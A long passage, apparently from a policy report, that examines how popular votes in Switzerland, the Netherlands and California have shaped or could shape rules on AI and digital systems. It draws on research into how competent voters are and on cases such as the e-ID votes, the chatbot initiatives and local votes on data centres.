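A decree on face recognition at the border could work in the same way. Voters might approve the money and the purpose, and officials would later choose the supplier, the error rate and the number of cameras. To give voters more control, parliament would have to put limits on error rates or data storage in the decree or in a law.

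People also have to know about a system before they can object to it. A federal stocktake is meant to show where authorities use AI and where there are risks, according to Inside IT's *So will der Bund den Umgang mit KI regeln* (2026). A public list of systems would help opponents find the law or budget item behind each one, though they still couldn't call a vote on most of them.

### What cantonal voters can decide

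Citizens have more direct power in the cantons, which run the police, schools and many hospitals. According to Ezzaini and colleagues, eight cantons, including Schwyz and Solothurn, require a popular vote on changes to their laws. A police law permitting face recognition could go to a vote there without anyone collecting signatures. Some cantons also allow referendums on ordinances passed by the cantonal parliament, or on single administrative acts such as the award of a licence.

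Cantonal voters can also decide on spending. In Lucerne, a vote is mandatory if the canton wants to spend more than 25 million francs at once. A hospital computer system with built-in AI might cost that much. Police software costing two million francs would not require a vote under this rule, even if it affected more people's rights, because the threshold is based on price. Cantons can avoid a vote by showing that existing law obliges them to spend the money, for example to replace an outdated system.

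Two cantons have used constitutional votes to create a right to digital integrity, which extends the protection of body and mind to a person's digital life. Geneva's voters accepted it on 18 June 2023 with 94.2% in favour, and Neuchâtel's on 24 November 2024 with 91.5%. Both amendments came from the cantonal parliaments, so nobody had to collect signatures.

Geneva's article covers protection from the misuse of data, security in the digital space, a life offline and the right to be forgotten, but it does not mention automated decisions. A Pirate Party initiative in the canton of Zurich proposed a right not to be judged by a machine. Even that right might not apply once an official had approved the machine's decision. The federal Data Protection Act has the same gap.

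These votes have changed less than one might expect from the majorities. Cantonal constitutions must comply with federal law, which governs how private companies process personal data. A Geneva resident could invoke the new right if the canton's software wrongly refused them a benefit, but it would help little in a dispute with a bank. The article also sets no penalties and bans no particular system, so its effect depends on later cantonal laws and court cases.

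The clause with the clearest consequences for AI lets Geneva's authorities have personal data processed abroad only if the data are adequately protected there. An office that wants to send residents' files to a foreign chatbot must meet that condition before it signs the contract.

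## Whether voters can judge technical proposals

An AI act will contain clauses that few voters could explain, such as rules for testing recruitment software for discrimination. People who think AI law is too technical for a popular vote usually argue that voters don't know the facts, that they can't tell how a law would affect them, and that campaigners can easily sway them with money or false information. Each claim is partly true, but Swiss voters make up for much of what they don't know by relying on parties and other organisations. That may be harder to do on AI.

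### What voters know

In the VOX surveys, held after every national vote since 1981, pollsters have asked a sample of Swiss citizens to name the proposal, describe it and explain their choice. Sciarini (2017), in *Le comportement de vote en démocratie directe*, reviews the studies that use these answers to measure competence. Depending on the study, between a sixth and a third of voters count as incompetent, and between a sixth and more than half count as highly competent. The estimates differ mainly because the researchers set different standards. In the most pessimistic study, they were strict about whether a voter's reasons were relevant to the proposal.

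Researchers agree more about what makes voters competent than about how competent they are. Voters know more when they are interested in politics, when the subject is familiar, or when the campaign is intense. An intense campaign can partly make up for an unfamiliar subject. Many people use chatbots and would have some idea what a law on them was about, but a law on supervising the companies that train the models would need a much more intense campaign.

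Reading up on a technical law takes an evening and will almost never change the result, so it can be rational not to bother, as Benz and Stutzer point out. In *Interests and information in referendum voting*, Christin, Hug and Sciarini (2002) found that the least informed voters in federal votes of the 1990s were more inclined to keep the status quo, though in some votes the well-informed were more sceptical.

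The tendency to vote no on proposals that are hard to judge can change a result. Suppose 60 of 100 voters would support an AI act if they understood it, and a quarter of the voters on each side find it too hard to judge. If those people stay at home, the act passes by 45 votes to 30, which is still 60%. If they all vote no, it gets 45% and fails. The same would happen to an act that loosened the rules, so the tendency favours whatever rules already exist.

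### How advice can replace knowledge

In 1988, Californians voted on five competing measures on car insurance. Lupia (1994), in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, used an exit poll to test whether badly informed voters could manage with a single piece of advice. The poll asked voters what the measures would do and whether they knew the insurance industry's position on each. Lupia then compared the votes of badly informed people with those of well-informed people who also knew the industry's position.

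The original knowledge score gave people points for leaving a box blank if the right answer was no, so someone who skipped a question could count as well informed. A stricter score counts only the boxes people ticked and deducts a point for each wrong one. The table shows how many percentage points separated the badly informed from the well informed under each score.

| Measure | Knew the industry's position, original score | Knew it, stricter score | Didn't know it, original score | Didn't know it, stricter score |
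|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition 100 | 0.5 | 8.4 | 27.8 | 31.5 |
| Proposition 101 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 7.7 | 11.1 |
| Proposition 103 | 0.6 | 3.4 | 49.4 | 35.8 |
| Proposition 104 | 0.0 | 6.4 | 17.8 | 17.8 |
| Proposition 106 | 2.0 | 8.4 | 34.8 | 35.2 |

The result is less striking with the stricter score, but badly informed voters who knew the insurers' position still voted much more like well-informed voters. This was a survey rather than an experiment, so people who knew the industry's position may have differed in other ways. The questions also tested whether voters knew what was in the measures, which is easier than knowing how the measures would affect insurance prices.

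*Models from: The Democratic Dilemma* (Lupia, 2004) presents a model in which advice persuades a voter only if the voter believes that the adviser may know something and is more likely than not to share the voter's interests. Suppose a voter thinks an AI act has a 40% chance of benefiting them, and a well-informed trade union recommends a yes vote. Assume that the union tells the truth if it shares the voter's interests and misleads them if it doesn't. If *b* is the voter's first estimate and *c* is the chance that the union shares their interests, the new estimate is *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *c*)).

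| Chance that the union shares the voter's interests | New estimate that the act benefits the voter |
|---|---|
| 50% | 40% |
| 55% | 45% |
| 80% | 73% |

In this example, the voter needs to be more than 60% sure they can trust the union before voting yes. If they trust an organisation that is working against them, its advice leaves them worse off than no advice would. Lupia argues that penalties for lying, or a good chance that somebody will check the claim, can make advice trustworthy even when the adviser's motives are doubtful.

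### How Swiss voters use parties and arguments

The political scientist Hanspeter Kriesi studied the federal votes of the 1980s and 1990s. According to Sciarini, Kriesi found that voters' most common shortcuts were following their preferred party or relying on their trust in the government. The least competent voters were more likely to abstain or vote for the status quo. But most voters relied far more on the campaign's arguments than on any of these shortcuts.

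That last finding may be too flattering. VOX interviewers asked people how they had voted long before asking what they thought of the arguments, so some may have chosen arguments to fit their vote. Party loyalty also affects which arguments people find convincing. *Referendum campaigns can end up convincing voters that their preferred party is right* (Colombo and Kriesi, 2017) found that, in two Swiss votes, people did pay attention to the arguments but increasingly agreed with those of their own party. This would explain why voters so often side with their party even though only a minority can say what it recommended.

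Researchers have also tried to measure whether voters choose what suits them. Alessandro Nai compared badly informed voters with well-informed ones who held similar values, across 75 proposals from 1999 to 2005. On average, 63% of the badly informed voted the way a clear majority of their well-informed counterparts did. Random voting would have produced 50%, so the shortcuts helped only modestly. Christin and colleagues had earlier found that badly informed voters voted like well-informed supporters of the same party in some votes but not in others.

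Thomas Milic used an easier test by checking whether people's votes matched their own opinions of the main arguments. Across 157 proposals put to a vote between 1993 and 2007, they matched for an average of 70% of voters. The figure was about 90% for an initiative against buying fighter jets and only 36% for a decree on wine growing. An AI proposal with a simple question, such as whether the police may use face recognition, would probably be closer to the fighter jet initiative, while a law on technical documentation might be closer to the wine decree.

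### Complexity and personal interests

The best evidence on complicated laws is *How do voters react to complex choices in a direct democracy?* (Hessami, 2016), which covers 153 optional and mandatory referendums between 1978 and 2010 but no initiatives. Hessami measured a proposal's complexity by counting the separate subjects described in the official booklet the government sends to voters. The count ranged from 1 to 12 and averaged 3.7. Hessami compared proposals on the same ballot, allowing for their policy area and the recommendations of parliament, unions and business associations.

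Support was highest for proposals with about seven subjects. Hessami estimates that a proposal with seven subjects gets about 13 percentage points more support than an otherwise similar one with a single subject, and about eight points more than one with 12. Extra subjects seem to attract more kinds of supporters, but beyond about seven, the difficulty of judging the whole package seems to outweigh this advantage. Only 17 of the 153 proposals had more than seven subjects, so the drop above seven is less certain than the rise before it.

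Hessami used VOX surveys from 1981 to 2010 to examine how people coped with optional referendums. In about 39% of nearly 43,000 answers, respondents said they found it rather difficult to judge what a proposal would mean for them personally. Each extra subject in a proposal raised the chance of difficulty by 2.8 percentage points on average. The increase was 3.5 points for people with only compulsory schooling and 1.5 for university graduates. People who had difficulty were about 26 points more likely to abstain and, if they voted, about 14 points more likely to vote no.

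The planned Swiss AI legislation covers five broad areas. If the booklet described each as one subject, the law would be well below the point where extra complexity starts to lose votes. However, counting subjects doesn't measure how hard each one is to understand. A law that only limited the computing used to train a model would count as simple, although many voters would not know what the limit meant.

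Voters consider their own interests when they can see them. Sciarini reports that car owners were less likely to support environmental proposals in 27 votes between 1990 and 2003. In cantonal votes on spending, people who lived farther from a planned hospital or sports hall were more likely to reject it. Distance mattered less for flood or avalanche protection, whose benefits are spread more widely. An AI act would have both kinds of benefit. Job applicants can easily imagine a computer rejecting them, but few people can work out what they personally gain from a yearly risk assessment.

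### What voters said about the e-ID

After voters rejected the privately issued e-ID in 2021, gfs.bern's *VOX-Analyse März 2021* (2021) identified privacy concerns and distrust of the private issuers as the main reasons. The survey covered 3,070 voters, and individual considerations counted for more than party slogans, according to Keller (2021), in *VOX-Analysis*. The parties recommending a yes had won more than half the vote at the previous election, yet the law clearly failed. Voters objected to who would issue the e-ID, which was a political choice they could judge without understanding the encryption.

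gfs.bern's *VOX-Analyse September 2025* (2025) is based on interviews with 3,270 citizens, including 2,311 who had voted, after the narrow yes to the state-run e-ID. Of those who voted yes or no on the e-ID, 81% said they had found it rather easy to understand, compared with 61% for a property tax reform on the same day. Their answers don't prove that they understood it. People who found the subject hard may also have stayed at home, since 11% of non-voters said the day's subjects were too complicated and 13% said they couldn't decide.

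In the e-ID vote, 64% of voters said they had known from the start how they would vote, 28% decided during the campaign and 8% at the last moment. Their general view of technology seems to have guided them. Among those who thought digitalisation made life easier, 85% voted yes, compared with 15% of those who saw it as a problem for society. This 70-point gap is wider than the gap between the supporters of any two parties.

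The supporters' most popular argument was that a state e-ID would avoid dependence on technology companies. About 76% of voters agreed with it, so at least half of those who voted no must have agreed too. They were not necessarily confused, since someone can prefer a state e-ID to a private one and still not want the state to issue one, or worry about people who are less comfortable online. Trust in the Federal Council and in the data protection commissioner was closely linked to a yes vote.

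A month after the vote, the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Nach der Abstimmung, was jetzt?* (2025) asked how the authorities could communicate better about digital proposals, and whether the proposals themselves were right, given the distance between politicians and the public. The second question is more useful for AI. After 2021, changing the issuer met the main objection, which a better leaflet would not have done.

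### Campaign money and false information

In 1982, a researcher argued that money could buy a Swiss popular vote, citing a correlation between newspaper advertisements and the results of about 40 votes. Better studies have found a smaller effect. According to Sciarini, Kriesi first found that the government's ability to win over other parties mattered more than campaign money. Later work by Kriesi and others showed that spending can tip a close vote.

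In the first e-ID vote, supporters placed about nine times as many newspaper advertisements as opponents, according to Swissvotes, and still lost heavily. But the opponents ran fewer than ten, so neither side advertised much. The California campaign on car insurance was far more expensive, with insurers spending over $65 million, trial lawyers about $15 million and consumer activists about $2 million. The only measure to pass was Proposition 103, which the consumer advocate Ralph Nader supported and the insurers opposed.

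Campaign spending could have mattered more in the second e-ID vote, where the result would have been reversed if about 10,500 voters had switched sides. An AI company facing a similarly close vote would have good reason to pay for a last round of advertisements.

Until recently, Swiss campaigners did not have to tell voters who was funding them. Disclosure rules first applied to the 2023 election, and have covered popular votes since March 2024. Parliament passed them as an indirect counter-proposal to an initiative on transparency. Anyone who spends more than 50,000 francs on a federal campaign must declare their expected income before the vote and their actual income afterwards. They must name everyone who gives more than 15,000 francs, and may not accept anonymous donations or money from abroad. The Swiss subsidiary of a foreign AI company could presumably still donate.

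The studies of campaign money cover votes held before these rules, so they can't show whether disclosure changes results. Disclosure should at least help voters judge advice. A leaflet warning that an AI act will harm small businesses is less convincing if a large software company paid for it, and voters can see why without reading the act.

False information can come from the authorities too. In February 2016, 50.8% of voters rejected an initiative against tax disadvantages for married couples. The government had said that about 80,000 working couples were affected, when the real number was about 454,000. The Federal Supreme Court annulled the result three years later, in 2019, the first time it had annulled a federal vote.

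AI makes false material cheaper to produce. During the 2023 election campaign, the centre-right FDP used an AI-generated picture of climate activists blocking an ambulance, and a politician from the Swiss People's Party posted a fake video of a Green rival. A fake released just before voting day would come too late to influence most voters, because they vote by post. But in the 2025 e-ID vote, 8% of voters decided at the last moment. That is over 200,000 people, about ten times the margin.

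### Whose advice to follow on AI

Party advice works best when voters know what a party stands for. Sciarini reports that in votes on foreign and immigration policy between 1992 and 2006, better-informed supporters of every party were more likely to back the government when the parties were united. When the parties were split, better-informed voters divided more sharply along party lines. Both patterns require parties to send a clear message.

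Party positions on digital questions can change within a few years. In 2021, the Swiss People's Party supported the e-ID law and the left opposed it. In 2025, 69% of Social Democratic sympathisers voted for a second e-ID law, compared with 24% of People's Party sympathisers. The two laws differed, so both groups may have been consistent. But a voter who assumed in 2025 that the left still opposed the e-ID would have been wrong.

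AI may be harder still, because politicians from six parties support the Internet Initiative, while a minister from the People's Party wants international AI rules to stay minimal. A voter who normally follows the People's Party can't easily tell from this how the party would want them to vote on an AI act. Attitudes to technology may not help much either. People who distrust digitalisation mostly voted against the e-ID, but they might vote for an AI act if they saw it as a limit on technology companies, or against it if they distrusted the authority in charge.

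Expert advice is also less useful when experts disagree. In the trade union example, a voter who was 80% sure of the union raised their estimate from 40% to 73%. If an equally well-informed and trusted engineer then recommended a no, the estimate would fall back to 40%. Experts who disagree about how fast AI will improve may still agree that a particular clause is badly drafted, so campaigners could help voters by asking experts narrower questions.

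Some voters will ask a chatbot about a proposal. It can explain a clause in simple language, which could help people with little schooling, who struggle most in Hessami's data. But its maker may be one of the companies the law would regulate. By Lupia's reasoning, voters should trust its recommendation only if they think it probably serves their interests or if someone independently checks its answers. Asking it to explain the official text is safer than asking it how to vote.

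### What parliament, the booklet and citizens' panels add

Members of parliament can't master every bill either. Lupia points out that legislatures deal with hundreds or thousands of bills and leave much of the fact-finding to committees, which depend on civil servants and experts. Most legislators therefore rely on shortcuts for most bills. If not knowing the details disqualified voters from deciding on an AI act, it would also disqualify many members of parliament.

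But members of parliament usually have better shortcuts than voters. They can question the colleague who studied the bill, and a colleague who misleads them once will find it harder to persuade them next time. In Lupia's model, this kind of penalty for lying makes advice reliable. Unlike voters, members can also amend a clause they don't understand. Voters can benefit from this work by following parliament's recommendation, and to some extent they do. Hessami estimates that an extra ten percentage points of support in the National Council is associated with 2.6 percentage points more support at the ballot.

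Since 1978, the government has had to send voters an official booklet before every national vote. It describes the proposal, gives both sides' arguments and includes the legal text. According to gfs.bern, 87% of voters used the booklet in September 2025, compared with 82% who used newspaper articles and 31% who used social media. Its effect on votes is hard to isolate because so many people read it that researchers have few similar non-readers to compare them with.

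In a citizens' panel, ordinary people study a proposal for other voters. In November 2019, about 20 randomly chosen residents of Sion spent four days studying an initiative on affordable housing, and the town's voters received their report before the vote. Oregon used a similar panel in 2010 for a measure on mandatory prison sentences, which 21 of the 24 members opposed. In an experiment, people who read the panel's statement were much less likely to support the measure than people who hadn't, but the measure still passed. For an AI act, a panel could question engineers, employers and job applicants, then write a page for the booklet sent to voters. Its members would not be seeking re-election or selling a product, which may make their advice easier to trust than a party's or a company's.

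## Votes on digital and AI rules in the Netherlands and the United States

Oregon is one of 21 American states where citizens can write an ordinary state law and put it to a vote, according to Ballotpedia's *California AI Companion Chatbot Regulations Initiative (2026)*. Californians can do this too, and can also challenge a law their legislature has passed. The Netherlands had a weaker system from 2015 to 2018, when voters could call a referendum on a new law, but the result did not bind parliament.

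| | Swiss optional referendum | Dutch referendum, 2015–2018 | California referendum on a law | California initiative for a law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures | 50,000 | 300,000 | 546,651 | 546,651 |
| Share of voters | 0.9% | 2.3% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Time to collect | 100 days | Six weeks | 90 days | 180 days |
| Signatures per day | 500 | 7,100 | 6,100 | 3,000 |
| Effect of the vote | Binding | Advisory, and only if turnout reached 30% | Binding | Binding |

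The percentages assume about 13 million Dutch voters and 23 million registered Californians. California's number is 5% of the votes cast in the last election for governor, so the election of November 2026 will change it.

### The Dutch vote on the intelligence services

In 2017 the Dutch parliament passed an act that let the country's two intelligence services intercept internet traffic from cables in bulk. Opponents called it the *sleepwet*, or dragnet act, because it would sweep up messages from people who weren't suspected of anything. The services could keep the data for up to three years and pass it to foreign partners before examining it. But the act also created a panel that must approve interception in advance, so repealing it would have removed a safeguard.

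Five students in Amsterdam started the signature drive. They collected more than 380,000 signatures, with help from a satirical television programme that explained the act to its viewers. People could fill in the form online and sign it on their screens, and the organisers printed the forms and handed them in. The case suggests that easier signing can help a small group without money, although the television programme also helped.

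On 21 March 2018, 49.4% voted against the act, 46.5% voted for it and 4% left their ballots blank. Turnout was 51.5%, well above the required 30%, because many towns were electing their councils on the same day. Two years earlier, a referendum on an EU treaty with Ukraine had a turnout of only 32.3%.

A minimum turnout rule can make staying at home the best tactic. Suppose a result counts only if turnout reaches 30%, and 20% of the electorate wants to vote against a law while 15% wants to vote for it. If both groups vote, turnout is 35% and the law loses. If its supporters stay at home, turnout is 20% and the result doesn't count. Swiss campaigners can't win this way because Swiss referendums have no minimum turnout.

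After the no vote, the Dutch government had to decide again whether to repeal the act or bring it into force. It announced in April that it would keep the act with some changes. Interception would have to be "as targeted as possible", the services would have to decide each year whether they still needed the data, and they would assess their foreign partners sooner. The act came into force on 1 May 2018, less than six weeks after the vote.

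Dutch opponents therefore got concessions within weeks, whereas the Swiss waited more than four years for a new e-ID law. But the Dutch concessions were much smaller. The services kept the power to intercept cable traffic in bulk, which had angered people most. Citizens could no longer call a referendum by July 2024, when a temporary act took effect that makes interception easier in investigations of countries that attack Dutch computer systems.

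The governing parties had agreed in October 2017 to abolish the Dutch referendum. The lower house voted for abolition in February 2018, a month before the vote on the intelligence act, and the Senate followed in July. A clause in the repeal act exempted it from a referendum. Ordinary majorities were enough because an ordinary law had established the Dutch referendum. The Swiss parliament could abolish the optional referendum only with the approval of voters and cantons.

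Dutch citizens still cannot force a national vote. To give them a binding referendum, both chambers must pass a constitutional amendment, then pass it again by a two-thirds majority after an election. One proposal completed the first round in 2021 but fell short of two thirds in the lower house in 2022. The Socialist Party then introduced another, which must pass the same two rounds. If the amendment were adopted, parliament would also need to pass an implementing act.

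Even if it still existed, the Dutch advisory referendum would not cover most AI rules. It excluded laws that only carried out treaties or decisions of international organisations. The EU's AI Act also applies directly in the Netherlands, so there is no Dutch version for voters to reject. They could at most have challenged Dutch rules that went beyond it.

### California's privacy law of 2018

The property developer Alastair Mactaggart spent more than three million dollars on an initiative that would have let Californians find out what personal data a company held about them and stop the company from selling it. By spring 2018 the campaign had about 629,000 signatures, far more than the 365,880 then required. Technology companies faced an expensive campaign they might well lose.

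Mactaggart offered to withdraw the initiative if the legislature passed a similar law by 28 June, the last day he could withdraw it. Lawmakers wrote and passed one in about a week, with no votes against. The governor signed it on the final day, and Mactaggart withdrew the initiative.

A 2014 reform allowed sponsors in California to withdraw an initiative after officials verify its signatures. They must do so at least 131 days before the election, according to Ballotpedia's *List of California ballot initiatives that were withdrawn after signature verification*. The legislature extended the rule to referendums in 2023. By December 2024, sponsors had withdrawn 14 measures that had qualified for the ballot.

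The companies had good reason to prefer a law from the legislature, which could amend it by a simple majority. They began lobbying for changes before the law took effect in 2020. Mactaggart responded with a second initiative, Proposition 24, which 56% of voters approved in November 2020. It created a privacy agency and required the agency to write rules on automated decisions.

Those rules came into force in January 2026. From January 2027, companies must tell people before using such software for important decisions, for instance on jobs or loans, and in many cases must let them opt out. This is a rare example of a popular vote leading to binding rules on AI, though companies will not have to comply until more than six years after the vote. Under pressure from business, the agency limited the rules to software that replaces or largely replaces human judgement. An employer can therefore avoid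 them if a recruiter properly reviews the software's ranking, much as under the Swiss Data Protection Act.

### Two chatbot initiatives become one

In October 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have restricted children's use of AI chatbots, and signed a milder one. Common Sense Media, a child advocacy group that had sponsored the vetoed bill, filed an initiative with similar provisions on 22 October. The initiative would have barred minors from some companion chatbots, which imitate human relationships, and kept pupils from using smartphones at school. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, filed a rival initiative on 5 December. CalMatters reported that OpenAI's text largely repeated the law Newsom had signed.

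If voters had accepted both measures, only the one with more yes votes would have taken effect. Suppose 58% had accepted the strict Common Sense measure and 62% the mild OpenAI measure, because nearly everyone who wanted strict rules also accepted the mild ones. The mild measure would have won even if most voters preferred the strict one. Swiss voters can prevent this with the deciding question on their ballots. Californians who preferred the strict measure would have had to vote against the mild one and risk getting neither.

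On 9 January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media announced a merged measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. "Rather than confuse voters with competing measures, we're working together", Common Sense's founder James Steyer said, according to Ballotpedia News' *OpenAI and Common Sense Media announce joint California ballot initiative*. The merged measure dropped the school smartphone ban and a ban on minors using chatbots capable of sexually explicit conversation. It would have required companies to estimate users' ages, assess risks to children every year, offer parental controls and pay for independent audits.

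The measure needed 546,651 signatures, which is 5% of the votes for governor in 2022, according to the California Secretary of State's *Proposed Initiative has Entered Circulation* (2026). CalMatters wrongly described it as a constitutional amendment and gave the threshold for those, 874,641. Bell, McAndrews & Hiltachk's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026), the text filed with the state, amends the Business and Professions Code, and the Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-036* (2026) calls the measure a "statutory initiative."

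Sponsors could begin collecting signatures on 10 February. Two days later, the advocacy groups Encode AI and Fairplay welcomed OpenAI's decision not to pursue the initiative, in a statement published by Fairplay (2026). The measure was still formally pending, and in March a coalition that included the privacy organisation EPIC (2026) urged OpenAI to withdraw it completely. The initiative lapsed for lack of signatures on 21 August, according to the California Secretary of State. Common Sense's original initiative had lapsed in July.

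Californians had also proposed two initiatives on the development of AI models, the closest thing to a popular check on the most capable models, but neither reached the voters. One would have created a commission with the power to license AI companies and refuse them permission to expand their systems' capabilities. Its sponsor withdrew it on 26 February, three weeks after it was cleared for signature gathering, according to Ballotpedia's *California Establish AI Safety Commission Initiative (2026)*. The other would have required some organisations that had moved from nonprofit to for-profit status to get a state board's approval before materially expanding their technology. Its supporters did not collect enough signatures by August.

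### Whether the initiative produced Adam's Law

On 10 September 2026 Newsom signed Adam's Law, a broader act on children and chatbots. It is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025. His parents have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT coached him.

The law covers much of the same ground as the merged initiative but is stricter in several respects:

| | Merged initiative | Adam's Law |
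|---|---|---|
| Checking age | Companies could use their own estimates | Companies must use the age signal required by a 2025 state law |
| Enforcing the new duties | Only the attorney general | Families can also sue over several kinds of violation |
| Harmful output | Companies would take reasonable steps against listed risks | Companies are liable if they fail to take such steps |
| Audits | Full reports confidential | Findings go to the attorney general |
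| Later changes | Two thirds of both chambers | A simple majority |

Some evidence links the initiative to the legislation. Steyer said in January that the campaign would pursue "every avenue, from the legislature to the ballot", according to Ballotpedia News. Wikipedia's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition* describes how Common Sense met opponents in February, and the backers then put the measure on hold and turned to negotiating with the legislature. OpenAI pledged $10 million to a committee set up to support that effort. In March, Common Sense Media's *Statement on New Legislation in California to Protect Kids* (2026) backed the new bill.

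This shows that the sponsors moved from the ballot to the legislature, but not that lawmakers passed Adam's Law because of the initiative. The bill's three authors credit lawmakers, families and safety experts in the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*, and don't mention a ballot measure. The legislature had also passed a strict bill in 2025, before anyone had filed an initiative, but Newsom vetoed it.

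OpenAI's own strategy had changed too. In 2025 the company supported the aim of a federal moratorium on state AI laws. Forlini (2026) reports in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* that a year later it was negotiating over Adam's Law with the people who wrote it. Google, Meta, Amazon and Anthropic also took part. Anthropic secured an exemption on the grounds that it doesn't allow users under 18.

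The 2018 deal is much better evidence than the 2026 bill that an initiative can force a legislature to act. Mactaggart already had the signatures and offered to withdraw his initiative if legislators met his terms, which they did on the last possible day. In 2026 the sponsors had stopped campaigning about six months before lawmakers passed the bill. The initiative may have led OpenAI to negotiate sooner, but the threat of a vote was weak by the time the legislature decided.

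### Changing a law that voters have approved

Critics worried that the merged initiative would make stricter rules harder to pass later. California's legislature normally needs voters' approval to change an initiative they have passed, unless the initiative allows changes without it. The merged initiative allowed changes with a two-thirds vote in each chamber and the governor's signature, provided they were consistent with the initiative's purposes and furthered them.

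An amendment would have needed the votes of 54 of the Assembly's 80 members and 27 of the Senate's 40, so 14 senators could have blocked it. John Bennett, who directs a Californian campaign on technology and democracy, described the problem in LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*: "We can't just come back and change this in a year or two".

Lawmakers can sometimes reach a two-thirds majority, as they did when Adam's Law passed the Senate by 39 votes to 0 and the Assembly by 64 to 4. The requirement that amendments further the measure's purposes could have caused more trouble, because a company might argue in court that a new duty did not further them. Bennett, Haworth and colleagues (2026) predicted "extensive litigation" over this point. They also objected that most of the measure's protections depended on a definition of severe harm that covered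 only serious physical injury and not mental distress. If voters had accepted the measure, adding mental distress would have required both a two-thirds majority and a judge who agreed that the change furthered the measure's purposes.

Sponsors choose the rule for amendments when they write the text. Proposition 24 lets the legislature amend it by a simple majority if the change serves the measure's purpose. Proposition 22 of 2020, which exempted companies such as Uber and DoorDash from having to treat their drivers as employees, is much harder to amend. Most amendments require seven eighths of each chamber, or 70 votes in the Assembly and 35 in the Senate. The companies spent about $200 million on the campaign, according to CalMatters.

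An AI company could therefore use an initiative to protect itself from stricter rules by proposing duties it already meets, spending heavily on the campaign and making the result difficult to amend. This would be harder with a Swiss initiative because parliament writes the details in an ordinary law, which it can later tighten.

### How the bail industry stopped an algorithm

California's referendum allows opponents to suspend a law until the next statewide election. In August 2018 the governor signed a law to abolish cash bail, the money that people pay to stay out of jail while they await trial. Courts would instead have relied on risk assessments, which use an algorithm to estimate how likely someone is to miss a hearing or commit another offence. The law would have put bail bond companies out of business in the state.

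Their trade association, the American Bail Coalition, collected enough signatures to suspend the law before it took effect. On 3 November 2020, 56.4% of voters rejected it, so California kept cash bail. The industry would have benefited even if voters had approved the law, because the old system had continued for over two years after the governor signed it.

This vote is probably the nearest American equivalent to a Swiss referendum on an AI act, although the law covered much more than software. Some civil rights groups opposed the law because they feared that the algorithm would reproduce racial bias in police and court records. That put them on the same side as the bail industry, which wanted to keep the existing system for other reasons. The Swiss e-ID vote of 2021 also united opponents of a particular use of technology with people who had other reasons to keep the existing system.

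Rejecting the algorithm meant keeping cash bail, so voters who disliked both could only choose between them. The legislature had offered no third option, such as having judges decide without either.

### Votes on data centres

Americans have voted far more often on data centres, the buildings that house AI computers. Towns and counties held 41 such votes on 3 November 2026, and voters favoured limits in 40 of them, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). They approved a limit or a statement of opposition in 27 cases and rejected a proposal that would have helped or endorsed data centres in the other 13.

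| Measure | Number | What voters did |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | Approved |
| Partial ban, for example on large centres only | 12 | Approved |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Approved |
| Zoning rules for areas that had none | 2 | Approved |
| Popular vote required for certain projects | 2 | Approved |
| Financial guarantees from developers seeking tax incentives | 1 | Approved |
| Non-binding statement of opposition | 2 | Approved |
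| Non-binding statement of support | 7 | Rejected |
| Rezoning of land for industry | 4 | Rejected |
| Data centres as a permitted use of certain land | 1 | Rejected |
| Terms for a village's negotiations with a developer | 1 | Rejected |
| Review requirement for large developments | 1 | Rejected |

The last measure, in Harwood, North Dakota, was the only one in which voters declined to add a limit. All four rezoning votes took place in Wilmington, Ohio. Nine of the 41 measures were non-binding, and the side favouring limits won 31 of the other 32. It had also won all six votes held earlier in the year.

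Three more votes were due in December. Clarksville, Arkansas, was to decide on bonds for two data centre projects, and Mandan, North Dakota, was to vote on a ban.

People are most likely to organise a vote where a developer has chosen a site and the neighbours are already angry, so these places are not a random sample of America. Towns that welcome the jobs and tax revenue may never hold a vote. Still, the results suggest that voters readily use a veto when a project is nearby and they can see its drawbacks.

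Grove City, Ohio, now requires a popular vote on developments that use more than 50 acres of land, 20 megawatts of electricity or 500,000 gallons of water a day. Residents can understand these thresholds without knowing anything about AI, and opponents don't have to collect signatures each time. A similar rule for AI models might require a vote on any model trained with more than a certain amount of computation, but few voters could judge how one more model would affect them.

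The local votes decide where companies may build data centers, but not how they may use them. A company that cannot build in Grove City can train the same model in Texas and still offer it to Grove City residents, so the town's vote does not make the model safer or less likely to deceive users or discriminate against job applicants. A vote against a data center also doesn't mean that residents want stricter AI rules. A resident who uses a chatbot every day may object only to the noise or the electricity bill.

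If enough towns refused to host data centers, companies would have to pay more for sites or wait longer for computing power, and AI development might slow a little. But a developer needs only one willing town, so this would happen only if every attractive site faced opposition.

### Conditions that would change a veto on AI law

Paid signature gathering makes it easier for a wealthy company, and harder for everyone else, to veto a Californian law by referendum. At an assumed $10 each, the 546,651 signatures needed in California would cost about $5.5 million. The 50,000 needed for a Swiss referendum would cost about 250,000 francs, at five francs each. If an AI law would cost a company $20 million a year and a referendum suspended it for two years, the company would save $40 million. Paying for the signatures would therefore be worthwhile even if the company expected to lose the vote.

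The money raised for measures that never reach voters shows how much a credible threat of a vote can be worth. Before the 2024 election, sponsors withdrew six Californian measures that had qualified for the ballot, including referendums against laws on oil wells and fast-food wages. The state's Supreme Court removed a seventh. The campaigns behind these measures had raised $180.5 million by the end of March, according to Ballotpedia News. A country that wanted to limit the advantage sponsors gain from such threats could ban payment per signature, shorten the suspension of challenged laws or let those laws apply until the vote.

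The United States has no national referendum, so Californians could approve or reject only state rules on AI, and Congress could override the result with a federal law. Switzerland's optional referendum applies to federal laws, which override cantonal ones. A veto in one American state is therefore closer to a cantonal vote than to a Swiss federal referendum.

In December 2025, President Donald Trump ordered officials to challenge state AI laws in court and to propose a federal law that would override many of them. Under the order, the proposal should leave child safety and data centre infrastructure to the states, and these are the two subjects American voters and campaigners have mostly dealt with. State rules on testing the most capable models would be far more vulnerable to a federal override. If 60% of Californians approved such tests and Congress then forbade states to require them,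 the companies could stop testing despite the vote.

Dutch voters would face a similar limit even with a binding referendum, because the Netherlands cannot repeal an EU regulation on its own. Switzerland has more legal freedom, but its exporters must still follow the EU's AI Act.

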